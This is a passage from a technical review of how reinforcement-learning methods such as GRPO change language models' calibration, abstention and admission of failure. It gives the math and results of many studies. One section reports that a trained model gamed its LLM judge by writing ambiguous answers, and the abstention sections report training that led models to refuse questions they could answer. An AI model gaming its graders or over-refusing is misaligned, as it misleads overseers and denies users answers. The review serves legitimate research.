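The proposed replacement, CAPO, gives the most weight to pairs in the wrong order. It excludes right responses to which the original model assigned very low probability and wrong responses to which it assigned very high probability. With CAPO, the score on AIME 2025 was 0.78 and 0.79 for the two models, and accuracy was about the same as with GRPO or better. Applying the exclusions to GRPO without the new weighting did not improve the ranking.

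Other measurements of separation are mixed. In Ma and colleagues' mathematics tests, AUROC fell for both kinds of confidence, ending near chance for stated confidence. On their three coding benchmarks, AUROC rose, for example from 0.659 to 0.788 on one version of LiveCodeBench. Wang and colleagues' study of confidence priors used the same base model and training problems but found a small rise for stated confidence on mathematics. The two projects used different benchmarks and training set-ups, and the results don't show which difference mattered.

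### Abstention

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on DeepScaleR using PPO, then tested them on questions that have no answer, mostly because information is missing or contradictory. They instructed the models to put "I don't know" in the answer box if they did not know, but in the standard runs every training question had an answer, so that reply never earned a reward.

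Shi and colleagues use the term "hallucination tax" for the drop in how often models refuse unanswerable questions after reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. Three of the four models ended with refusal rates of 9% or less on all three test sets. The fourth, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, refused 16% of the unanswerable factual questions and none of the mathematical ones.

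They then replaced 10% of the training questions with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. Qwen2.5-7B then refused 81% of the unanswerable word problems, up from 1%. It also refused 94% of the unanswerable factual questions, a type it had never trained on. Its accuracy on answerable mathematics fell by between 0 and 8 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B hardly changed until unanswerable questions made up 30% of the data. Only the questions and their rewarded replies changed, not the algorithm, so this is good evidence that abstention had disappeared because it was never rewarded.

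*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a much wider range of questions, such as how much of a drug to give a dog whose weight the user hasn't mentioned. The benchmark combines 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. A reply counts as an abstention if the model says it doesn't know, adds a suitable caveat or points out what information is missing. Another language model judges the replies, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

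Kirichenko and colleagues compared successive checkpoints of Tülu 3, an openly documented model, to find where in training abstention declines. Training the model to imitate example responses, and then on human preferences, mostly increased abstention, except on questions with missing context. The final stage, PPO with verifiable rewards for mathematics and instruction following, reduced it. The pattern held at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because each checkpoint continues from the previous one.

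The study's best-known figure, an average 24% drop in abstention, is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning. It comes from comparing two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1, with the non-reasoning models they were trained from. That training taught them to reason by imitating written examples, without reinforcement learning. The examples may have taught them to always answer, or the long reasoning format may itself encourage it.

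### What longer reasoning does

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the second possibility by cutting off s1.1's reasoning after 512 to 4,096 tokens. More reasoning improved accuracy but either left abstention unchanged or reduced it, depending on the dataset. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The reasoning often expressed doubt that the final answer left out, and sometimes the model invented the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar mismatch, in which reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that seven newer reasoning models tended to do worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, while reasoning for at least as long. It attributes the gap to reasoning training because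 the models' instruction-tuned versions did better, but that comparison doesn't separate the effects of imitation from those of reinforcement learning.

Longer reasoning seems to improve the calibration of stated confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary ones, and that Qwen3 was much better calibrated with its thinking mode on than off. Ordinary models also became better calibrated, on two datasets and by all three measures used, when the prompt included three examples of slow reasoning. They had no further training, so the benefit comes at least partly from the reasoning itself. These results provide little evidence about whether reinforcement learning improves or harms calibration, because none of them compares the same model before and after that training.

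The two sets of findings are compatible. If doubt surfaces during the reasoning, the model can report it when a prompt asks for its confidence. It can then state a fairly sensible 40%, yet give the same answer without expressing doubt when the prompt asks only for an answer.

Studies of factual errors also disagree. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) reports that one research group found that imitation followed by reinforcement learning reduces hallucination, while either stage alone tends to increase it. Another group found that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after imitation.

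### Admitting failure

Comparing a model before and after a single training run may also be misleading. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) repeated the same GRPO training 20 times on Countdown, a task in which a model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to report when its attempt had failed, then trained it with a reward for success alone and no KL penalty.

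The final models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. That share averaged 63%, compared with 68% before reinforcement learning. Ten runs ended above the starting level and ten below, so a researcher with only one run could have reported either a large loss of honesty or a clear improvement.

Very small differences produced this spread. Changing only how the hardware split each batch, which alters rounding errors but not the intended calculation, gave admission rates from 19% to 85%. In the most extreme of eight further tests, ten continuations from one saved state ended with admission rates between 11% and 88%. Admission rates also varied widely in OLMo-2-1B and in a 32-billion-parameter model that reported failures because it was prompted to.

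Admissions of failure appear mainly in failed responses, so in a group with both successful and failed responses, they tend to share the failed responses' negative advantage. Feng and colleagues found a negative advantage for admissions in all 517 relevant groups they examined. In three pairs of runs, the admission rate rose by an average of 19 percentage points when they shielded the words of the admission from this penalty. But shielding did not reliably reduce the spread between runs, so the penalty does not explain that spread.

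A harmless phrase showed much the same pattern. When the initial training included "Thanks for the question" without any rule for when to use it, its frequency after reinforcement learning ranged from 0% to 90%. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, the model still followed the rule perfectly at the end of 19 of 20 runs. Loose specification in training made a behavior unstable, and a hedge on an answer that every sample shares is also loosely specified.

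### How much comes from agreeing samples?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of unanimous groups, but several show that abstention can fall without them. It fell in Shi and colleagues' experiments and in the final stage of Tülu 3, which both used PPO, whose advantages don't depend on a group. The distilled models in *AbstentionBench* also abstained less, without any reinforcement learning of their own. The GRPO runs in the CAPO experiments didn't use standard-deviation normalization, so it can't explain their worse ranking.

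CAPO computes advantages by comparing right responses with wrong ones in the same group, so a unanimous group gives no gradient, just as in GRPO. Yet the ranking improved under CAPO and got worse under GRPO, so the difference must come from how the two methods treat mixed groups.

Unanimous groups don't correct the model. If all eight samples give the same wrong answer with 95% confidence, the model will keep giving that answer with 95% confidence unless training on other questions changes this.

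An experiment could measure how much harm that does by adding a reward for well-calibrated confidence only to unanimous groups in one set of runs and only to mixed groups in another, then comparing both with correctness-only training. Given the spread Feng and colleagues found, each version would need many runs.

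## Does dividing by the group's standard deviation push models toward overconfidence?

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can push models toward overconfidence when the reward scores abstention or stated confidence, because it cancels the difference between a mild and a severe penalty for a wrong answer. This cancellation is most complete when the sampled answers agree. A reward that scores only correctness has no such difference, so the division only changes how much each question counts.

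### Why the size of a penalty cancels

Suppose a group's rewards take just two values, $r_H$ and the lower $r_L$, and a fraction ρ of the responses earn the higher one. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, write the group's mean and standard deviation as

$$\mu = \rho\, r_H + (1-\rho)\, r_L, \qquad \sigma = (r_H - r_L)\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$$

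Subtracting the mean leaves $(1-\rho)(r_H - r_L)$ for the higher reward and $-\rho(r_H - r_L)$ for the lower one. Dividing by σ removes the gap $r_H - r_L$ from both:

$$\hat{A}_H = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}, \qquad \hat{A}_L = -\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

The advantages now depend only on how many responses earned each reward. One example is a group with seven wrong answers and one abstention under the three-outcome reward. In the table, "centered" means the trainer subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO.

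| Penalty for a wrong answer | Intended threshold for answering | Abstention, normalized | Abstention, centered | Each wrong answer, normalized | Each wrong answer, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +2.65 | +0.875 | −0.38 | −0.125 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +2.65 | +2.625 | −0.38 | −0.375 |
| 9 | 0.9 | +2.65 | +7.875 | −0.38 | −1.125 |

A developer who raises the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 9 wants the model to answer only when it is 90% sure instead of 50% sure. After normalization, this group has the same effect on training at either penalty. So does a group with only right and wrong answers, which gets the same advantages as it would under a 0/1 reward.

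In groups that contain all three outcomes, the penalty for wrong answers still has some effect, but dividing by the standard deviation weakens it. With two right answers, one abstention and five wrong answers, raising the penalty from 1 to 9 raises the abstention's normalized advantage from 0.44 to 1.15. Subtracting the group mean without dividing would raise it from 0.375 to 5.375.

### Any penalty can act like a penalty of one

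The cancellation also moves the threshold at which answering pays. Che and colleagues work this out for a model that rarely answers, so that a group contains at most one answer and the rest are abstentions. The lone answer gets an advantage of $+\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. If *q* is the chance that it is right, its average advantage is

$$(2q-1)\sqrt{G-1}$$

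This is positive whenever *q* is above 1/2, the threshold for a penalty of one. With the designed penalty of 4.5, the model should answer only when *q* is above 0.82. Normalized training also encourages answers whose chance of being right is between 0.50 and 0.82, which the penalty was supposed to discourage.

Che and colleagues confirmed the formula by enumerating all possible groups for penalties from 1 to 9. They also trained a four-parameter switch that chose between answering and abstaining, using input from a frozen Qwen2.5-1.5B model. With groups of 64 and 256 responses, the penalty made no difference once the model gave fewer than about one answer per group. This is good evidence that the arithmetic holds on real questions, but it does not test GRPO on a full model. Their full-model runs used RLOO, which does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

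When answers are somewhat more common, so that a group usually contains several, their calculation gives back the intended threshold. But it treats the answers in a group as right or wrong independently of each other. Agreeing answers are all right or all wrong together, so a group that mixes them with abstentions always has just two reward values. With *n* answers and G − *n* abstentions, each answer gets

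$$+\sqrt{\frac{G-n}{n}} \ \text{ if right}, \qquad -\sqrt{\frac{G-n}{n}} \ \text{ if wrong}$$

The two are equal in size, so answering again is worthwhile when *q* is above 1/2. So when the sampled answers agree, the effective penalty is 1, no matter how often the model abstains.

Here *q* has to be an average over many questions that the model can't tell apart, since the shared answer to any single question is either right or wrong. Suppose that on such questions seven responses give the same answer and one abstains, that the answer is right 70% of the time, and that the penalty for a wrong answer is 9. The model should then abstain. The abstention's average advantage is +1.75 with centering alone but −1.06 with normalization, so training with normalization discourages abstaining.

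The error can also go the other way. A penalty below one is meant to encourage guesses that are right less than half the time, and normalization would discourage some of them. With a penalty of exactly one, as in *TruthRL*, normalization leaves the threshold unchanged, which Che and colleagues cite as one reason that method could work. They also find that error penalties can lead a model to refuse everything, but this also happens with RLOO.

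### Confidence targets that the user sets

If normalization hides the size of the penalty, a model should have trouble learning to follow different penalties on request. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports this failure. In its Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT) method, each prompt includes a threshold *t*, and the model is supposed to answer only if its confidence exceeds *t*. A wrong answer receives a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*). The trainer drew a new *t* between 0 and 1 for each training example. The trained model's refusal and hallucination rates were each about the same at every threshold.

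He and colleagues blame the reward signal, rather than either of the two earlier explanations they summarize, which were that training on so many thresholds at once is too noisy and that a single model lacks the capacity for many attitudes to risk. When they reproduced ERT with groups of eight, groups containing all three reward values, the only ones that carried direct information about the threshold, were rare and became rarer. Groups with a single value, which give no reward gradient, eventually dominated, and most of the others had two values.

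Their own method, RLEC, subtracts the mean and does not divide. This creates a new difficulty, because the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 1. At a target of 0.99 it is already 99, so a few groups with high targets can dominate an update. RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards by a factor that shrinks as the target *p* rises:

$$(1-p)^b \times \left\{\,1,\; 0,\; -\frac{p}{1-p}\,\right\}$$

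The braces list the rewards for a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. If an answer has probability *q* of being right, its expected reward is $(1-p)^{b-1}(q-p)$, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when *q* exceeds *p*, whatever *b* is. When the target *p* is 0.9, the rewards for right and wrong answers are 1 and −9 if *b* is 0, but 0.1 and −0.9 if *b* is 1. The trainer raises *b* steadily from 0 to 1, which gives a strong signal early and smaller updates later. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel the effect of *b*, because *b* scales every reward in the group equally.

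He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 examples. Half were mathematics problems, and half were questions about supplied paragraphs, some with the relevant paragraphs missing. They compared abstention rates during training at targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

| Version | Do abstention rates differ between targets? |
|---|---|
| RLEC | yes, from about the middle of training |
| RLEC with division by the standard deviation | hardly |
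| RLEC with *b* fixed at 0 | yes, from early on, but with sharp fluctuations |
| RLEC with *b* fixed at 0.5 | yes, but only after about 400 steps |
| RLEC with *b* fixed at 1 | hardly |

The second row is the most direct evidence, because only the division changed. Each version was trained only once, which would be a serious weakness if the difference were small, but the curves go from clearly separate to nearly overlapping. The curves in the reproduction of ERT also nearly overlapped on both validation sets.

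The last row shows that removing the division is not enough. With *b* at 1, a right answer earns 1 more than a wrong one whatever the target, so groups without abstentions again carry no information about the target. Groups with abstentions still carry that information, but the model hardly learned to use it.

Larger groups did not make ERT effective either. He and colleagues doubled the group size to 16, which roughly doubled the compute needed for sampling. Groups with three reward values still disappeared quickly on the paragraph questions. More of them remained in mathematics, but the abstention rates there largely overlapped. The weakened signal in three-value groups may explain part of this.

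In the final tests on eight benchmarks, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased RLEC's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. The same increase in the target made almost no difference with ordinary correctness training, ERT or *TruthRL*'s fixed penalty. With a target of zero, the model had to answer every question, and RLEC got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for ordinary correctness training.

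The target also gave fairly fine control over abstention. On two years of AIME problems, He and colleagues varied the target in steps of 0.01 and drew 1,024 samples per problem at each target. Abstention rose steadily with the target, including between 0.90 and 0.95, a range not used in training. At low targets, abstaining removed many wrong answers and almost no right ones.

RLEC helped much less on difficult factual questions. The researchers measured how far accuracy on answered questions fell below the target, averaged over targets from 0 to 0.9. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this shortfall was 0.013 over all test questions, compared with 0.049 after ordinary training. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, it was 0.381 compared with 0.389. A 30-billion-parameter version did only slightly better there, at 0.368. The models abstained more on these questions, but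 the answers they still gave were mostly wrong. Removing the division lets the penalty affect training, but doesn't teach the model which facts it lacks.

### Agreeing answers with different stated confidences

The same cancellation affects rewards for stated confidence. In a hypothetical group of eight responses that give the same answer, seven state a confidence of 0.95 and one states 0.60. The reward is minus the Brier penalty. Adding a reward for correctness would change all eight rewards by the same amount, so it would not affect their advantages.

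| Shared answer | Reward for stating 0.95 | Reward for stating 0.60 | Advantage of the 0.60 response, centered | Advantage of the 0.60 response, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | −0.0025 | −0.16 | −0.138 | −2.65 |
| wrong | −0.9025 | −0.36 | +0.475 | +2.65 |

Any one group pushes the model toward whichever confidence happened to suit the outcome. A sensible confidence can only emerge from the average over many similar questions. If the shared answer is right on a fraction *q* of them, the average advantage of the lower confidence is

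$$\text{centered: } -0.138\,q + 0.475\,(1-q), \qquad \text{normalized: } 2.65\,(1-2q)$$

With centering alone, training favors a stated confidence of 0.60 over 0.95 when accuracy is below 0.775, the midpoint between the two, so the model moves toward whichever value is closer to its accuracy. Normalization lowers that threshold to 0.5. At an accuracy of 0.6, a stated confidence of 0.60 is exactly right, but its average normalized advantage is −0.53.

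The same threshold of 0.5 applies to stated confidences other than 0.95 and 0.60, and to scoring rules other than the Brier score, as long as the higher confidence gets a higher reward when the answer is right and the lower one gets a higher reward when it is wrong. The advantages are not strictly proper, even though they are computed from a strictly proper reward.

Normalization pushes the model's confidence toward certainty on questions it gets right more than half the time, and toward zero on questions it gets right less than half the time. Zero is too low if the true rate is 30%. The effect on consistent errors therefore depends on whether the model can distinguish the kind of question that produces them. If it can, normalized training still lowers its confidence on those questions. If it can't distinguish consistent errors from a larger number of right answers, it learns to state near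 certainty for all of them.

The practical drawback of centering in such groups is that confidences change very slowly once they agree closely. If the eighth response stated 0.94 instead of 0.60, its centered advantage would be only −0.001 for a right answer and +0.017 for a wrong one. The normalized values would still be −2.65 and +2.65, so a difference of one percentage point would produce a full-sized update.

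### Predicting outcomes that depend on chance

Bereket and Leskovec tested this effect with prompts that ask for the probability of an event. All responses in a group are scored against the same outcome and differ only in the probability they state, so each group has the same structure as a set of answers that agree but express different confidence. The reward was the log of the probability that the response gave to the actual outcome.

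Their first experiment used a minimal simulated model with 10,000 questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own rate of "yes" outcomes, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The model saw only the category and chose one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted the results of a real biological screen that used CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to reduce the activity of individual genes. The model stated the chance that reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in the cell.

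| Method | Simulation: ECE | Simulation: AUROC | CRISPR: ECE | CRISPR: AUROC | CRISPR: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

In the simulation, GRPO ended up choosing 0.99 for every category with a rate above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category with a rate below it, as the two-confidence example predicts. With evenly spread rates, these choices should give an ECE of about 0.24, which matches the measured value of 0.239. Accuracy did not suffer, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 a prediction falls.

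Clipping did not cause the overconfidence in the simulation. The results were nearly identical with one or ten updates per batch, and even with a clipping limit of 0.001.

The choice of checkpoint may exaggerate the CRISPR gap. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated all four methods at the point in training where the three besides GRPO did best on validation data. GRPO's validation reward had started to fall much earlier. An earlier GRPO checkpoint might have been less overconfident, although the fall in reward is also a sign that training was making the predictions worse.

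Their explanation covers groups with many different stated probabilities. Let *q* be the true probability of the event, *c* a stated probability and *r*(*c*, *y*) its reward when the outcome is *y*. For large groups, the average GRPO advantage is approximately

$$q\,\frac{r(c,1)-\mu_1}{\sigma_1} + (1-q)\,\frac{r(c,0)-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the average reward and the typical spread of rewards in the group when the event happens, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the same when it doesn't. Without the two divisions, the expression is the true advantage.

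Once most stated probabilities are above one half, rewards vary more when the event doesn't happen, because the most confident predictions then score far worse than the cautious ones. So $\sigma_0$ is larger than $\sigma_1$, and dividing by the standard deviation weakens the training signal from the cases that should make the model more cautious. In the Brier illustration, the standard deviation is 0.179 when the answer is wrong and 0.052 when it is right, so wrong answers lose weight by a factor of 3.4 relative to right ones. The bias makes predictions more confident, which increases this factor and strengthens the bias further.

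Bereket and Leskovec simulated this normalization for an event with a true probability of 0.7. When the stated probabilities were spread evenly, the normalized advantages were close to the true ones. When the stated probabilities clustered around 0.7, normalization made the advantages of bolder predictions too high, and the error was larger when the cluster was above 0.7. The advantages showed the same pattern with a Brier reward, but the researchers did not train a model with it.

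Results from real forecasting give some further support for training without the division. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model on questions about future events, using a version of GRPO that omits the division. On 1,265 test questions, the model's ECE was 0.054, close to the 0.043 for prices on the prediction market Polymarket. Its Brier score was clearly worse, at 0.192 compared with the market's 0.151.

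### The case for dividing

A serious argument for dividing by the standard deviation is that it helps a model learn to answer correctly faster. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) build on the fact that gradient methods can safely take larger steps where the objective curves less. They prove that, for a question with success rate *q* and a 0/1 reward, the curvature is at most a constant times the reward variance, *q*(1 − *q*). Dividing by the standard deviation therefore enlarges the steps on questions where the objective is flatter.

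In a simplified model with exact gradients and no interference between questions, GRPO has a better proven convergence bound than the same method without the division. The improvement requires the average standard deviation of rewards to be below 0.4, which is the value at a success rate of 20% or 80%. In a training run with a 7-billion-parameter model, this condition held almost from the start. The assumption of no interference held less well, because gradients for different questions became increasingly aligned during training.

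Dividing by the standard deviation improved accuracy in their experiments, but not in every setting. After 300 steps of training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on grade-school mathematics, accuracy on the training questions was higher with the division than without it, by about 3 percentage points for easy questions and about 7 for hard ones. The gap then narrowed. For a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training questions, the difference was no larger than the variation between runs.

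Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2026) also keep the division in *Learning to Correct*. They train models to retry a problem after a grader rejects the first attempt, and report that dividing improves optimization, with a comparison on maze navigation. "Calibrated" in the name of their method, Calibrated Attempt-Level GRPO, refers to how it weights the attempts, not to confidence.

Dividing by the standard deviation may help partly because it gives hard questions more weight. Under Bay and Yearick's formula, the division raises the weight of a group with one right answer in eight from 44% to 66% of an evenly split group's weight. In their simulated training on 6,000 prompts, GRPO made progress on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled.

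Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to lucky guesses. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that a single right answer among sixteen gets an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 in an evenly split group, whether the model reasoned or guessed. On a four-option question, pure guessing would produce four right answers in sixteen on average. If a lucky response sounded certain, training reinforces that certainty too. Dr. GRPO, which drops the division, reduces the extra weight but doesn't eliminate it. For a 500-million-parameter model, GRPO and Dr. GRPO had almost the same average accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks, 34.24% and 34.23%. An alternative that gives every right answer the same advantage reached 36.61%.

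He and colleagues likewise found almost no difference when they trained their 4-billion-parameter model with a correctness-only reward. Accuracy over all test questions was 58.5% with the division and 58.2% without it. The division may therefore matter most for small models or in the middle of training.

This defense is consistent with the evidence on confidence, because it relies on a property of 0/1 rewards that confidence rewards lack. With a 0/1 reward, the standard deviation for a question depends on the model's success rate. In the theory of Ge and colleagues, dividing by it multiplies the question's whole average gradient by one positive number, which changes the length of the step but not its direction. With a confidence reward, when the sampled answers agree, the standard deviation also depends on whether the shared answer is right. Dividing by it then gives right and wrong outcomes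 different weights, which can reverse the step's direction.

Ge and colleagues interpret Bereket and Leskovec's result as a trade-off in which removing the division by the standard deviation improves calibration but slows optimization. In the CRISPR results, removing it did not reduce final accuracy, which was 0.68 without the division and 0.67 with it.

Dropping the division does not reliably prevent overconfidence when training rewards only correctness, because the GRPO runs in the CAPO experiments omitted it and their ranking still got worse.

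A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. All questions in the batch then share one divisor, so a severe penalty in one group stays larger than a mild penalty in another. Ge and colleagues compared this version with ordinary GRPO and with training without any division. On harder mathematics with the 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy was between those of the other two. They did not measure its calibration.

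## Can a reward for abstaining teach a model when to say it does not know?

A reward for abstaining can teach a model when to say it does not know if the model already abstains sometimes and can answer enough of its training questions. If too many of the questions are too hard for it, the same reward can teach the model to refuse questions it would almost always get right.

### How a three-outcome reward restores the signal

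If a model samples seven identical wrong answers and one "I don't know", a correctness-only reward gives it nothing to learn from because all eight responses score the same. A reward that separates correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, scores the abstention highest in that group, whether or not the wrong answers agree. It still can't correct a consistent error until the model happens to abstain in one of its samples.

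When the group also contains right answers, the mean reward is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the group size. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones.

| Group of eight | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 wrong, 1 abstention | – | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1 right, 5 wrong, 2 abstentions | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
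| 3 right, 3 wrong, 2 abstentions | +1.15 | 0 | −1.15 |
| 5 right, 1 wrong, 2 abstentions | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |
| 8 abstentions | – | 0 | – |

*TruthRL* used this reward with GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. In one setting the models also received search results with each question. During training, abstentions became more common in groups without a right answer and rarer in groups with one. The table shows how Llama performed on CRAG with search results.

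| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Correctness-only reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Three-outcome reward | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

Compared with the correctness-only reward, the three-outcome reward lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and the error rate by 20.1. The paper's main measure, truthfulness, is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. This is also the average training reward, so the measure favors the method. But the three-outcome model would still score higher, 25.2 against 20.7, if each abstention were penalized half a point.

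The best evidence that the model abstains in the right places comes from questions that almost no method answered correctly. The three-outcome model abstained on 84.5% of them and got the rest wrong, while the correctness-only model gave wrong answers to nearly all. On questions that compare two things, errors fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, but abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%. Most of that improvement came from more correct answers, so a drop in errors does not always mean that the model expresses doubt better.

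*TruthRL* also varied the reward for abstaining. If a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1, and abstaining *r*, then answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + *r*)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
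| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

The model became more cautious as the threshold rose, probably because enough groups contained all three outcomes for the difference to survive normalization.

### The abstention trap

As long as an abstention earns more than a wrong answer, abstaining has an advantage in every group that contains only errors and abstentions. *KARL* examined how common these groups are by drawing eight responses per question from the same two models on NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA, two collections of factual questions. It left out groups with a single kind of response and groups with only right and wrong answers, because they can't directly affect abstention. Among the remaining groups, those with only errors and abstentions were the most common.

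Early training therefore pushes mostly toward abstaining. The push on each abstention weakens from +2.65 when one response in a group of eight abstains to +0.38 when seven do, but it stays positive. Once all eight responses abstain, the gradient is zero. *KARL* calls this the abstention trap. With batches of 64, three-outcome training quickly reached 100% abstention and stopped learning. With batches of 128 and 256, it lost accuracy early but did not collapse completely.

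*KARL* makes the reward depend on whether any response in the group was right. If at least one was, a right answer earns +1, and wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1. If none was, an abstention earns +1 and a wrong answer −1. *TruthRL* had tried something similar by drawing 256 responses per question before training and rewarding abstention on the questions that the model never got right. This did not improve on the plain three-outcome reward, perhaps because the set of questions labeled this way stayed fixed while the model changed. *KARL* instead uses each new group of responses to decide whether to reward abstention.

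Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a correctness-only reward, which gives groups of errors and abstentions no gradient, and the other half use the new reward. In the second, all questions use the new reward. These are the results on NaturalQuestions, the training task:

| Training | Llama: right / abstained / wrong | Qwen: right / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% / 6.0% / 55.3% | 23.0% / 32.5% / 44.5% |
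| Correctness-only reward | 56.3% / 0% / 43.7% | 37.0% / 0% / 63.0% |
| Three-outcome reward | 34.9% / 53.6% / 11.5% | 11.9% / 83.0% / 5.1% |
| *KARL* | 42.7% / 40.6% / 16.7% | 26.3% / 49.5% / 24.2% |

Under the three-outcome reward, a model should abstain on questions it gets right less than half the time, so a loss of accuracy alone does not show that the training failed. A fairer measure is the one the reward uses, right answers minus wrong ones. On this measure, *KARL* scores higher than three-outcome training in seven of eight comparisons across two models and four benchmarks. For Llama on NaturalQuestions, the scores are 26.0 and 23.4. The exception is Qwen on NaturalQuestions, where the three-outcome model leads by 6.8 to 2.1. Much of the extra abstention therefore lowered the three-outcome models' scores under the reward used to train them, especially on benchmarks they had not trained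 on.

The new reward also sets a much lower bar for answering. Consider a lone abstention among seven attempts that are each right with probability *q*. If the trainer only subtracts the mean, the abstention's average advantage is positive when

$$(1-q)^7 > q$$

which holds for *q* below about 0.20. Dividing by the standard deviation moves this to about 0.22. So the method encourages guesses that are wrong three times out of four, which helps explain why it makes more errors than the three-outcome reward. In groups of four the bar is about a third, and Llama did abstain more with groups of four (56.8%) than with groups of eight (40.6%). With groups of sixteen the bar is lower still, but abstention stayed about the same, at 42.2%.

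The mix of rewards in the first stage strongly affects the result. With only the new reward throughout, Llama answered 36.0% of questions correctly and abstained on 50.0%. With only the correctness-only reward in the first stage, it abstained on none, and the second stage couldn't restore abstention because the model no longer produced any abstentions to reinforce. This is the clearest evidence that a model can keep making a consistent error even when trained with a reward designed to correct it.

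*KARL* also reports that the trained model began to write ambiguous responses when a language model judged whether each response was right, wrong or an abstention. The judge could count an ambiguous response as right if it contained the reference answer and as an abstention if it didn't, so the model avoided the penalty either way. The researchers fixed this by detecting abstentions with fixed phrases and using the judge only for the other responses. A reward for expressing doubt can therefore teach a model to hedge everything, unless the grader can tell a real abstention from a hedged answer.

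### Adjusting the reward to the question

A single fixed reward for abstaining can also fail in the other direction. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, consider a reward $r_u$ for expressing uncertainty, between 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one. Let $P_r$ and $P_w$ be the shares of right and wrong answers in a group. They show that an uncertain response has a negative advantage when

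$$P_r > \frac{r_u}{1-r_u}\,P_w$$

With a reward of 0.8, this happens when right answers are more than four times as common as wrong ones, which means that more than 80% of the attempts were right. Zeng and colleagues call this a bias that makes strong models overconfident, but above 80%, answering earns a higher average reward than abstaining. Their objection is more convincing for a single response. A model may reach a dead end on a problem that it usually solves. Admitting this would be sensible, but the reward penalizes the admission because the other attempts succeeded.

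For weak models, uncertain responses may outweigh right ones in the update. In a group with one right answer, three uncertain responses and four wrong answers, again with a reward of 0.8 for uncertainty, the mean reward is 0.425. Before dividing by the standard deviation, the right answer has an advantage of 0.575 and the three uncertain responses have a total of 1.125, so training pushes about twice as hard toward uncertainty as toward the right answer.

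Both patterns appeared in training on competition mathematics. With fixed rewards, the rate of uncertain responses stayed near zero for Qwen3-8B, which is strong at these problems. The rate climbed to 100% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is weak at them, when the reward was 0.5 or more.

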